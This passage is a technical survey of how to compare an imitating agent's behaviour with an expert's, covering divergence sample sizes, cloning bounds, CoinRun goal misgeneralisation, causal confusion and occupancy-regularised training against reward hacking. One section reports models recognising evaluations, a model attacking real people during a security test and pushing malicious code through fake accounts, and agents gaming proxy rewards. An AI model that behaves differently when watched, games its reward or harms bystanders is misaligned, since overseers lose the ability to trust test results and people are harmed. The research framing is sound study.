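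Replay estimation extends the idea to robots, whose states never repeat exactly. Swamy and colleagues trained several clones from different random starting points, and treated the expert's action in a state as known to the extent that the clones agreed on it. On simulated walking and hopping robots, they used at most 20 recordings of about 1,000 steps each and added 100 simulated runs. In one task, replay estimation nearly matched the expert with 12 recordings, while ordinary matching made little progress. After publication, they fixed bugs and tuned ordinary matching further. This narrowed the gap on the noisier tasks, but they report that replay estimation was still significantly better.

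### Measuring the distance itself

An imitator can succeed without anyone knowing how far it is from the expert, but an evaluator wants to know that distance. Some measures of distance take far more samples to estimate than others.

MMD needs the fewest demonstrations because it only compares averages, and the error of an average over n independent samples shrinks as 1/√n, however many dimensions the states have. With a Gaussian kernel, the typical error from sampling one of the two distributions is at most 1/√n, so 100 samples bring it to 0.1 or less.

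The Wasserstein distance is much harder to estimate from samples in high dimensions. If n sample points are scattered over a d-dimensional unit cube, turning them into the full distribution means spreading each point's probability over a region of volume 1/n, which is about n^(−1/d) wide. In more than two dimensions, the error of the Wasserstein-1 distance is therefore about n^(−1/d). The table again omits constants.

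| Independent samples | MMD | Wasserstein-1, 3 dimensions | Wasserstein-1, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |

Reaching an error of 0.1 in ten dimensions takes about 100 samples with MMD and 10 billion with the Wasserstein distance. In the 393 dimensions of the simulated Humanoid, the Wasserstein distance would need far more samples than anyone could collect. In practice it needs fewer, because the number depends on the dimension of the set the states actually occupy. For example, a robot with a steady gait stays close to a closed loop of postures, which is one-dimensional.

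The sampled distance is also too large on average, for both MMD and Wasserstein, because it counts chance differences as real ones. This tends to make a good imitator look worse than it is, which is the safer mistake. The error may not matter much for ranking two imitators if it is about the same for both.

MMD's advantage is smaller than it appears, because its guarantee is weaker for rewards that change abruptly. In the earlier example of a cliff with a penalty of 100, the reward function had a norm of about 135. Limiting the error in average reward to 1 would require estimating MMD to within 1/135, which takes about 18,000 samples.

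For f-divergences, no fixed number of samples is enough in every case. The KL divergence from expert to agent is infinite if the expert visits even one state that the agent never visits. But if the expert spends only 1/(10n) of its time in that state, there is about a 90% chance that n samples from the expert will miss it, so the infinite divergence may go undetected.

Total variation never exceeds 1, but it has the same difficulty. If the expert and the agent both visit a trillion states equally often, the distance between them is 0. If those states are instead split at random into two halves, and the expert visits only the states in one half and the agent only those in the other, again equally often, the distance is 1. With 1,000 samples from each, almost certainly no state appears twice in either case, so nobody could tell the two cases apart.

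Sriperumbudur and colleagues describe two estimators of the KL divergence. One converges to the right value, but arbitrarily slowly for some distributions. The other is efficient but converges only to a lower bound. Sriperumbudur and colleagues also derive lower bounds on total variation from MMD and the Wasserstein distance. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, total variation is at least half the MMD. Such bounds can show that an agent is far from the expert, but not that it is close.

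### Sliced and entropic distances

Two variants of the Wasserstein distance need fewer samples. One is the sliced version, which averages distances along random lines. Each of these distances is one-dimensional, so under mild conditions the error shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, even when the original data has many dimensions.

However, the sliced distance is smaller and no longer gives the same guarantee about reward. Suppose an agent behaves exactly like the expert except that one coordinate is always 1 unit too high, and the reward falls by 1 for each unit of that coordinate. The agent's reward is then 1 lower than the expert's, and the Wasserstein distance is also 1. Only part of the shift appears along most random lines, so the sliced distance is about 0.26 in ten dimensions and 0.04 in 393.

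The error of the entropic version, which Sinkhorn's algorithm computes, also shrinks as 1/√n. But known bounds on this error include a constant that grows roughly as ε^(−d/2) as the blurring strength ε becomes small. In ten dimensions, halving ε multiplies the constant by 32, and offsetting that takes about 1,000 times as many samples. A large ε keeps the number of samples low but changes what is measured, because with enough blurring the Sinkhorn divergence turns into a kind of MMD.

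### Density ratios from a discriminator

The impossibility results for f-divergences do not apply under some assumptions about the density ratio. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) prove an error bound for ratios estimated with a discriminator. They assume that the samples are independent, the true ratio lies between two positive limits, and the discriminator's function class contains that ratio. With n samples, the average error in the estimated ratio, weighted by how often the reference policy visits each state, then shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4).

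The error in the learned log-ratio shrinks as n^(−1/4), slower than 1/√n, because the discriminator learns the ratio indirectly, by minimising a loss. Sampling puts an error of about 1/√n into the loss. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the log-ratio, so the error in the log-ratio is about the square root of the error in the loss. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 10,000 samples, and halving that error takes 16 times as many.

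The dimension of the states doesn't appear in this rate, but it may well affect how large a class of functions the discriminator needs, and the bound grows with the size of that class. The limits on the ratio matter even more. If the ratio can be anywhere between 1/100 and 100, the proof multiplies the error by about 200,000, which makes the bound useless for any realistic number of samples. The theorem doesn't apply if the agent visits a state the reference policy never visits.

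The theorem also assumes that the discriminator has finished training. Liu and colleagues found that in an existing program for a traffic simulator, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4 throughout. That is about 2 ln 2, the loss of a discriminator that always answers "50%". When they trained it for longer in each round, the loss fell from 1.4 to below 0.2. By the formula given earlier for GAIL, these losses correspond to Jensen-Shannon estimates of about 0 and at least 0.59, where the maximum is 0.69. The same two policies could therefore look identical or almost completely different, depending on how long the discriminator had trained. (A low loss isn't proof of a real difference either, because a discriminator can memorise its training samples. Testing it on fresh samples would reveal this.)

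### Why a long run is not many samples

The sample size in all these rates is the number of independent samples, so the caution from the guppy experiments about states within one run applies here too. In the two-state problem, 100 recordings contain 9,900 states after the first step, but 100 coin tosses determine all of them. An evaluator who treated the states as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.005 for the share of time in state 2, when the correct value is 0.05. An ordinary excess of 0.05 would then look like ten standard errors.

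That is an extreme case, but ordinary control tasks have the same problem. Suppose the correlation between one step's speed and the next is 0.99 and fades geometrically over longer gaps. A run of 1,000 steps then determines the average speed about as precisely as five independent samples would. Researchers who keep only every twentieth step of a recording therefore lose less information than one might expect.

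One way to get independent samples, which follows from the definition of the occupancy measure, is to end each run with probability 1 − γ after every step and keep only its last state and action. With γ = 0.99, each sample takes 100 steps on average. A simulated agent can easily produce 10,000 samples this way, but a person would have to give 10,000 demonstrations to produce as many.

Longer demonstrations don't necessarily help with learning either. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a clone's error rate in predicting the expert's actions doesn't generally fall as runs get longer, even though each run contains more data. This is true even when the learner only has to choose between two policies.

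### Cloning and the size of the policy class

Foster and colleagues nevertheless prove that cloning needs fewer demonstrations than earlier theory suggested. Their version minimises the logarithmic loss, which is the sum of ln(1/π(a | s)) over all recorded states and actions. Let Π be the set of policies that the learner can choose from, and suppose that it contains the expert's policy and that this policy is deterministic. With probability at least 1 − δ,

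loss in return ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and R is the highest total reward possible in a run. The length of the run doesn't appear.

The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the clone first disagrees with the expert, the two are in the same situation. The probability of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether one follows the expert or the clone, and the loss is at most R times this probability. To bound the probability of disagreement, Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' distributions over runs, which is the f-divergence with f(t) = (√t − 1)². Nobody has to estimate this distance from data, because the theory bounds it as long as Π contains the expert's policy.

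Suppose R is 100, δ is 0.05 and the learner has 1,000 policies to choose from. Limiting the loss to 1 then takes about 8,500 demonstrations, or about 14,000 if there are a million policies.

This doesn't contradict the rate of |S|H²/N, because the size of Π can still depend on the length of the run. With 10 states and 2 actions, a learner that follows the same rule at every step chooses among 2¹⁰ deterministic policies, so ln |Π| is about 7. If it can follow a different rule at each of 100 steps, ln |Π| is about 690. Most neural-network policies use the same parameters at every step, which is closer to the first case.

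Foster and colleagues checked the prediction by training clones on the simulated robot Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, using runs of different lengths. They scaled the rewards so that longer runs weren't worth more. The loss didn't grow with run length, and on BeamRider it fell slightly.

If the expert's choices are random, the loss shrinks only as 1/√n, multiplied by a term that depends on how much those choices affect the return. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this slower rate in general.

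### Adversarial imitation and the size of the reward class

Adversarial imitation needs enough demonstrations to identify which rewards would separate the expert from the learner. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses a method that alternates between two steps. The first looks for the reward function that most favours the expert over the learner. The second fits a model of the environment to the learner's own practice runs and uses it to plan a policy that earns more of that reward.

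Let |R| be the number of reward functions in the class (or, for an infinite class, the number needed to come close to all of them). Scale the rewards so that a run earns at most 1, and let ε be the loss that the user will accept. Apart from constants and logarithms, the method needs

σ² ln |R| / ε² + ln |R| / ε

demonstrations. Here σ² is the variance of the expert's return from one run to the next, which makes this a "second-order" bound. The size of the policy class doesn't appear. The amount of practice depends mainly on how complicated the environment is.

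The next table compares the main terms for the two approaches.

| Expert's choices | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| deterministic | deterministic | ln \|Π\| / ε | ln \|R\| / ε |
| deterministic | random | ln \|Π\| / ε | σ² ln \|R\| / ε² |
| random | either | σ² ln \|Π\| / ε² | σ² ln \|R\| / ε² |

The approaches differ most in the second row, which includes the two-state problem. A clone only has to learn which action the expert takes in each state, and a deterministic expert always takes the same one. An adversarial imitator has to learn how often the expert visits each state, which also depends on randomness in the environment.

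Suppose ln |Π| is 1,000, ln |R| is 10 and σ² is 0.04. In the second row, limiting the loss to 0.01 takes about 100,000 demonstrations with cloning and 5,000 with adversarial imitation. Limiting it to 0.0001 takes about 10 million with cloning and 40 million with adversarial imitation.

Which approach needs fewer demonstrations thus depends partly on whether it is easier to describe what a person does or what a person wants. Li and colleagues note that no demonstrations are needed if only one reward function is possible. If every bounded reward function is possible, ln |R| grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, and most of the advantage disappears. A narrow class requires fewer demonstrations but may leave out the person's true reward.

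Li and colleagues also tested their method on three simulated robots with 64 demonstrations each. These are the average returns over three training runs:

| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 |

Cloning did worst on all three, and on Humanoid it failed almost completely. This is compatible with the guarantee of Foster and colleagues, which is very weak at this scale. With 64 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, their bound exceeds the highest possible reward once there are more than 74 policies to choose from, and a neural network can represent vastly more. The guarantee also assumes that one of the network's policies is exactly the expert's.

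### What reward comparison has to sample

Comparing two known reward functions takes no demonstrations. The evaluator samples transitions from a chosen coverage distribution, computes both rewards for each transition, and correlates the results. The error of the correlation shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions, so 100 independent transitions are enough to estimate a correlation near zero to within about 0.1. EPIC also averages over random states and actions to remove shaping. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 random draws for each, that takes about two million evaluations of each reward function, but these take little compute and no human effort.

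The human effort goes into obtaining the person's reward function. A program that infers it from demonstrations needs enough of them to tell the possible rewards apart, and chance errors in the recordings can carry over into the inferred reward. Ranking pairs of behaviours, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient requires, may take less work. If the true coefficient is 0.67, then 100 independently drawn pairs give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.07.

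Even an evaluator who has both functions can miss the transition that matters if they sample transitions at random. In the earlier example of a million places, they would have a 99% chance of missing the bad one after checking 10,000 at random.

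## CoinRun: the same behaviour in training, different goals

Even unlimited samples can't distinguish two agents if every sample comes from states where both act alike. The best-known example comes from the computer game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents perform on levels they have never seen. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles and moving enemies to a single coin at the far right. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character touches it, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

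Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved it to a random accessible place in each level, the agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example of the problem.

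An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects overstates its interest in them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 altered levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view behind it. A clumsy coin-seeker could also succeed 59% of the time, but it would not spend all that time at the wall, which a record of visited states would show.

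When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the altered levels, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead spread the coin over the last fifth of each level. Variation helped less when Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze.

| Position of the goal in training | Behaviour when the goal could be anywhere |
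|---|---|
| CoinRun, always at the end | generally ran past the coin to the end |
| CoinRun, random in 2% of levels | missed the coin much less often |
| CoinRun, anywhere in the last 20% of the level | found the coin anywhere in the level |
| Maze, always in the top right corner | went to the corner and ignored the cheese |
| Maze, anywhere in a region around that corner | still relied on location until the region was quite large |

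### Why the distance on training levels is zero

A coin never moves during a run, so we can treat its position as part of the state and the choice of level as part of the starting distribution. Let w(e) be the share of runs that take place on level e. No run passes from one level to another, so the total variation distance between two agents' occupancy measures is the average of their distances on the separate levels:

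TV = Σₑ w(e) TVₑ.

In CoinRun, one agent might seek the coin and another the end of the level. The coin is at the end of every training level, so the same actions serve both goals. If the two agents choose the same actions in every state they reach, the flow constraint gives them the same occupancy measure. TVₑ and every other distance between their occupancy measures are then zero for every level with w(e) above zero.

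Real agents don't behave exactly alike in training. As in the proof that bounded a clone's loss, their runs match until the agents first act differently, so if that happens in 1% of runs, the total variation distance is at most 0.01. Two trained agents might well differ more than that, for instance because one jumps more. But an evaluator who found such a difference would learn about the agents' habits, not about which one is pursuing the coin.

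Suppose the coin is moved to a ledge above the fourth step, and the wall is ten steps from the start. The coin-seeker walks four steps, jumps and finishes. The end-seeker walks on to the wall and stays there. Their runs share only the first four time steps, so with γ = 0.99 the distance on this level is 0.99⁴, or 0.96, if the time after the coin-seeker finishes counts as time in an absorbing state. The distance has gone from zero to nearly its maximum, although neither policy has changed.

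CoinRun raises a serious objection to comparing agents by their behaviour. An occupancy measure depends on both the policy and the environment, so a distance between two occupancy measures compares the agents only where they were observed. Equal occupancy measures guarantee equal returns only in the environment where they were measured. The objection applies whatever the sample size or choice of distance.

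### How far altered environments reach

The obvious reply is to measure the distance over a wider set of environments, including some that the evaluator has altered on purpose. The formula above shows how far this helps. Suppose the evaluator tests on levels with shares w(e), and the agents later meet them with shares w′(e). If no level becomes more than K times as common, then

TV in the new mix ≤ K × TV in the tested mix.

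If one in 50 tested levels has a misplaced coin and every later level has one, K is 50. A measured distance of 0.001 then allows a later distance of up to 0.05. If the evaluator tested no levels with a misplaced coin, no finite K works. EPIC's regret bound has the same weakness when its coverage distribution leaves out a transition.

Averaging also hides differences that appear only in rare levels. In a mix where 2% of the levels look like the one with the ledge, the coin-seeker and the end-seeker are only 0.02 apart, which an evaluator could mistake for noise. Reporting the distance for each kind of level, or reporting the largest distance, avoids this. A similar choice arises in training, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies minimizing the worst-case regret instead of maximizing the average reward.

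"Move right" and "go to the wall" both explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through it every time. Deliberate alterations like this can be very informative, but somebody has to think of both explanations before building a level that separates them.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the reply on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Of these, 96 learned one goal and then another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 kinds of object, which gives 276 pairs, and ran each pair 100 times.

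Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second stage didn't reward them. Agents most recently trained on the same object could therefore have different goals. Mazes with two objects revealed this difference, which the final training mazes wouldn't necessarily reveal because they contained only the goal object.

The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Testing in some altered environments can therefore show how an agent will behave in others. This is the best evidence for the reply, and it goes beyond what the bound with K guarantees. However, the held-out pairs came from the same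 24 objects in the same kind of maze, so the experiment doesn't show that the scores would predict anything about a feature that the evaluator never thought to vary.

### Would comparing rewards do better?

If someone wrote down both goals, comparing them would be easy. One reward function gives 10 for touching the coin, and the other gives 10 for reaching the end. The evaluator can apply both to imaginary levels with the coin in the middle, without training an agent or running one. Suppose 1% of the sampled transitions reach the coin and another 1% reach the end. The correlation between the rewards is about −0.01, and the Pearson distance is 0.71, which is what one would expect for two unrelated rewards. (EPIC would first remove shaping, which could change the figure.)

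As with Mirage, though, the comparison fails if the coverage is too narrow. On the training levels alone, the two functions are equal, so the distance is zero.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody wrote down the agent's goal. The trained network turns an image of the screen into action probabilities and contains no reward function to read off. The closest thing is the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues showed it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference, which agrees with the agent's behaviour. But in the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the agent kept running. An evaluator who took the critic for the agent's goal would have predicted that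 the agent would stop there.

Inferring the goal from behaviour has the same ambiguity as inverse reinforcement learning, since both rewards fit every training run equally well. Imitators in the PointMaze test also behaved well, but the rewards learned alongside them were badly wrong elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues tried a version of this inference on a 20 by 20 grid. They calculated how probable a run would be for an agent heading for a particular square, averaged this over all possible target squares, and compared the result with the run's probability under simple rules that have no goal. For runs to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that the agent was pursuing a goal. For runs by an agent that had only memorised a route and could not find its way without it, the probability was 0.07.

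The method can also infer which objective the agent pursues from a list of candidates, but only after the goal has moved. Until then, "reach the goal" and "reach that square" are the same candidate. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that their definition of goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to get a low reward without specifying what counts as low.

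Armstrong and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their algorithm, ACE, recorded the first 50 time steps of 50 altered levels, without rewards. It then produced two reward functions that both fitted the training levels but gave different rewards on the altered ones. The researchers describe how a person could look at one typical image for each function and pick the function whose image shows the coin. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of altered levels. When it pursued the average of both functions, which required no human choice, it got the coin in 65.42%.

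The paper calls the problem solved, which seems too strong when the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. But it suggests a sensible division of labour, in which altered environments show where two goals lead to different behaviour and a person chooses between the goals. A person is needed because the training reward may not determine which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about yellow things or about lines, and a reward defined only for yellow lines fits both.

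Some policies, unlike large neural networks, are simple enough to read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained one such policy, a decision tree that applies a series of simple tests to what the agent observes, in a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree solved that grid, but reading it showed that it hadn't learned to look for the goal.

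### Imitators that rely on the wrong feature

Imitation learning has a similar problem, called causal confusion. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

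Suppose a recording lasts 100 steps and the driver brakes from step 41 to 60. The light is visible one step later, from step 42 to 61. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at steps 41 and 61, so it agrees with the driver 98% of the time. When the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on. The total variation distance between its actions and the driver's is 0.2, ten times the error on the recording.

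Here, comparing occupancy measures works and comparing actions in the expert's states doesn't. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the previous action to the state in five control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the clone with this extra information predicted held-out expert actions better than the clone without it, but earned less when it played. They also reproduce results from an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where some networks could see the car's own past path:

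| Measure | Without past path | With past path |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Distance driven | 269 | 145 |
| Interventions | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but all three driving measures got worse while the error on recordings fell. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this a widespread form of causal confusion, in which a clone that can see past observations repeats the expert's previous action.

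To find the right features, de Haan and colleagues train one network with a switch for each of n inputs, which gives 2ⁿ policies. They then either run some of these policies and compare their returns, or ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. The expert's answers are only needed to choose between these policies, so the method needed far fewer of them than DAgger.

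A clone of this kind shows its error in an ordinary test drive because its own actions break the link between the light and braking. The CoinRun agent's actions never moved the coin, so ordinary levels could not reveal its goal. Likewise, a clone that brakes for the paint of a pedestrian crossing, and not for the pedestrian, would pass until somebody stepped into an unmarked road, so finding the error requires changing the scene. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) does something similar by changing the state in which a run starts to identify irrelevant features without asking the expert or using a reward function.

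### Models that suspect a test

The tested environment can differ from the one that matters in that the agent is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new AI models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make these models possible to monitor are weakening. In one of AISI's examinations, a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

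This figure alone doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion, or even that it concluded it was in a test. To see what would follow if it did, suppose the model gets the same tasks in tests and in ordinary use. Write μₛ for its occupancy measure in runs where it suspects a test and μᵤ for the others. If it suspects a test in a share s of ordinary runs, then

TV between test and use = |0.96 − s| × TV between μₛ and μᵤ.

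The test is representative if either factor is zero. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of its ordinary work, the suspicion would make no difference to the comparison. If s is 1% and the two kinds of run are 0.1 apart, the distance between behaviour in the test and behaviour in use is 0.095. The reported 96% does not determine s or the distance between the two kinds of run.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes a related distinction between evaluation awareness, which is recognising a test, and evaluation invariance, which is behaving the same either way. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators examined the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. That suggests that μₛ and μᵤ differ. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the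 effect is or whether it makes the model behave better or worse.

One could try to estimate μᵤ from the 4% of runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, but there would be only about 40 of these in a test of 1,000 runs. If the model misbehaved in 5% of such runs, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in any of the 40. The tasks in these runs might also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from suspecting a test.

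Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to cyberattack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only in tests would also behave well in that case.

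Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both explanations fit the test results, just as the coin and the wall both fitted the training levels. Telling them apart requires tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates realistic working environments, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can still distinguish the simulation from real deployment.

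## Insulin, traffic and pandemic simulators: reward hacking as a shift in occupancy

In CoinRun, the reward function was correct but the agents learned a different goal. An agent can also go wrong by pursuing exactly what its reward function specifies. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulator in which self-driving cars merge onto a highway among human drivers. The designer wants short commutes but rewards the cars for the average speed of all vehicles. After training, a self-driving car stops on the on-ramp and stays there. This keeps highway traffic flowing freely and raises the average speed, but the drivers stuck behind the car never finish their commutes.

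Average speed is a proxy reward: the agent optimises it, but it only approximates the true reward. It is a sensible proxy as long as cars drive roughly as people do, because higher speeds then usually mean shorter commutes. The trained car spends its time stopped on a ramp for good, which human drivers almost never do, so its occupancy measure is far from theirs.

This suggests training the agent on the proxy reward but penalising it for moving too far from a trusted reference policy, such as a model of human driving. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, a 2023 workshop paper, proposed this and tested it in a grid world and a vehicle-control task. The work of Laidlaw and colleagues adds a definition of reward hacking, a theorem and more realistic tests.

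### Correlated proxies

A definition of reward hacking needs a standard for what counts as a proxy. An agent trained on the exact opposite of the true reward would do terribly, but nobody would say that it had hacked a proxy. The definition also needs a threshold for what counts as bad behaviour, because an agent that does a mediocre job after training on a reasonable proxy has not necessarily hacked it. Laidlaw and colleagues take both the standard and the threshold from the reference policy.

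A proxy reward is "r-correlated" with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by that policy's occupancy measure μ_ref. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

Earlier definitions were stricter. One line of work assumed that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most a fixed amount in every state. Another counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling. The new definition allows differences of any size in states the reference policy rarely visits, so it covers cases like the Mirage reward in the maze test.

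Reward functions learned from human ratings can also qualify as correlated proxies for the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a learned reward's mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

### How much true reward a policy is sure to gain

The main theorem limits how badly the true reward can turn out. Let the proxy gain be the agent's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Define the true gain in the same way. Then

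true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ],

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the agent's occupancy measure μ and the reference policy's,

χ² = Σ μ_ref (μ/μ_ref − 1)².

For example, it equals 0.25 if the reference policy spends half its time on pairs that the agent visits 50% more often and half on pairs that the agent visits 50% less often.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call them Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. The difference Z̃ − rZ is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Its average under the reference policy is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r². Under the agent's occupancy measure, its average is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, which is also the reference policy's average of

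(μ/μ_ref − 1)(Z̃ − rZ).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squares. Here the mean squares are χ² and 1 − r², so

proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √(χ² (1 − r²)),

and rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose an agent gains 0.4 standard deviations of proxy reward and χ² is 0.25. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.8, the true gain is at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125. If the correlation is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.066, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound is positive only if the correlation is above 0.6.

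A designer who can't observe the true reward can therefore maximise

average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. If the agent's score on this objective exceeds the reference policy's, the true reward has increased. However, choosing λ this way requires knowing r, and estimating r means scoring at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour by the true reward.

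The guarantee disappears if the agent visits any state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, because χ² is then infinite. It can also be useless when χ² is finite. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards and stays within the reference policy's support, but no policy has a lower limit above zero. They also construct environments in which the policy with the highest lower limit is optimal, so whether the theorem helps depends on the environment.

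The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to states the reference policy rarely visits. Suppose the reference policy spends 0.001% of its time on the ramp and the agent spends 1% there, and both divide the rest of their time among the other states in the same proportions. The total variation distance is about 0.01 and the KL divergence from agent to reference is about 0.06, but χ² is about 10. This sensitivity is useful if the true reward on the ramp is very low.

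### Why penalising actions is not enough

A more common way to keep an agent near a reference policy is to penalise differences in their action probabilities, which is easier because the program can compute them exactly. But a small difference in actions can lead to a large difference in visited states, as the doorway world showed. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in the simulator where an agent gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. One policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the patient's typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

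They also prove that no action penalty can give a guarantee like the one above, whichever f-divergence between action distributions it uses and whatever increasing function scales it. The proof uses an environment with four states. The agent can never leave two of them, and there the proxy and the true reward agree, which keeps the correlation positive. The other two states are A, which the agent can leave for B, and B, which it can never leave. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B, and the proxy swaps these values.

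Suppose γ is 0.99 and the correlation is 0.8. The reference policy leaves A with a probability of 1% at each step and spends 5% of its time in each of A and B. Another policy leaves A with a probability of 2%, so it spends 3.3% of its time in A and 6.7% in B. Its proxy reward is 0.033 higher than the reference policy's, and its true reward is 0.033 lower. But the KL divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over the run, is only 0.00013, so the penalty needs a weight of more than 250 to outweigh the gain in proxy reward.

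With γ at 0.999 and leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the loss is the same but the divergence is ten times smaller, so the weight must be ten times larger. Any guarantee for an action penalty would therefore have to depend on run length. The occupancy theorem's guarantee doesn't have this dependence. In the first case, χ² between the state occupancies is 0.011, and the theorem gives a lower limit of −0.037, close to the actual loss of 0.033.

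### Training with ORPO

Nobody can calculate χ² directly for a realistic environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, as in GAIL. Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy and record the states and actions.
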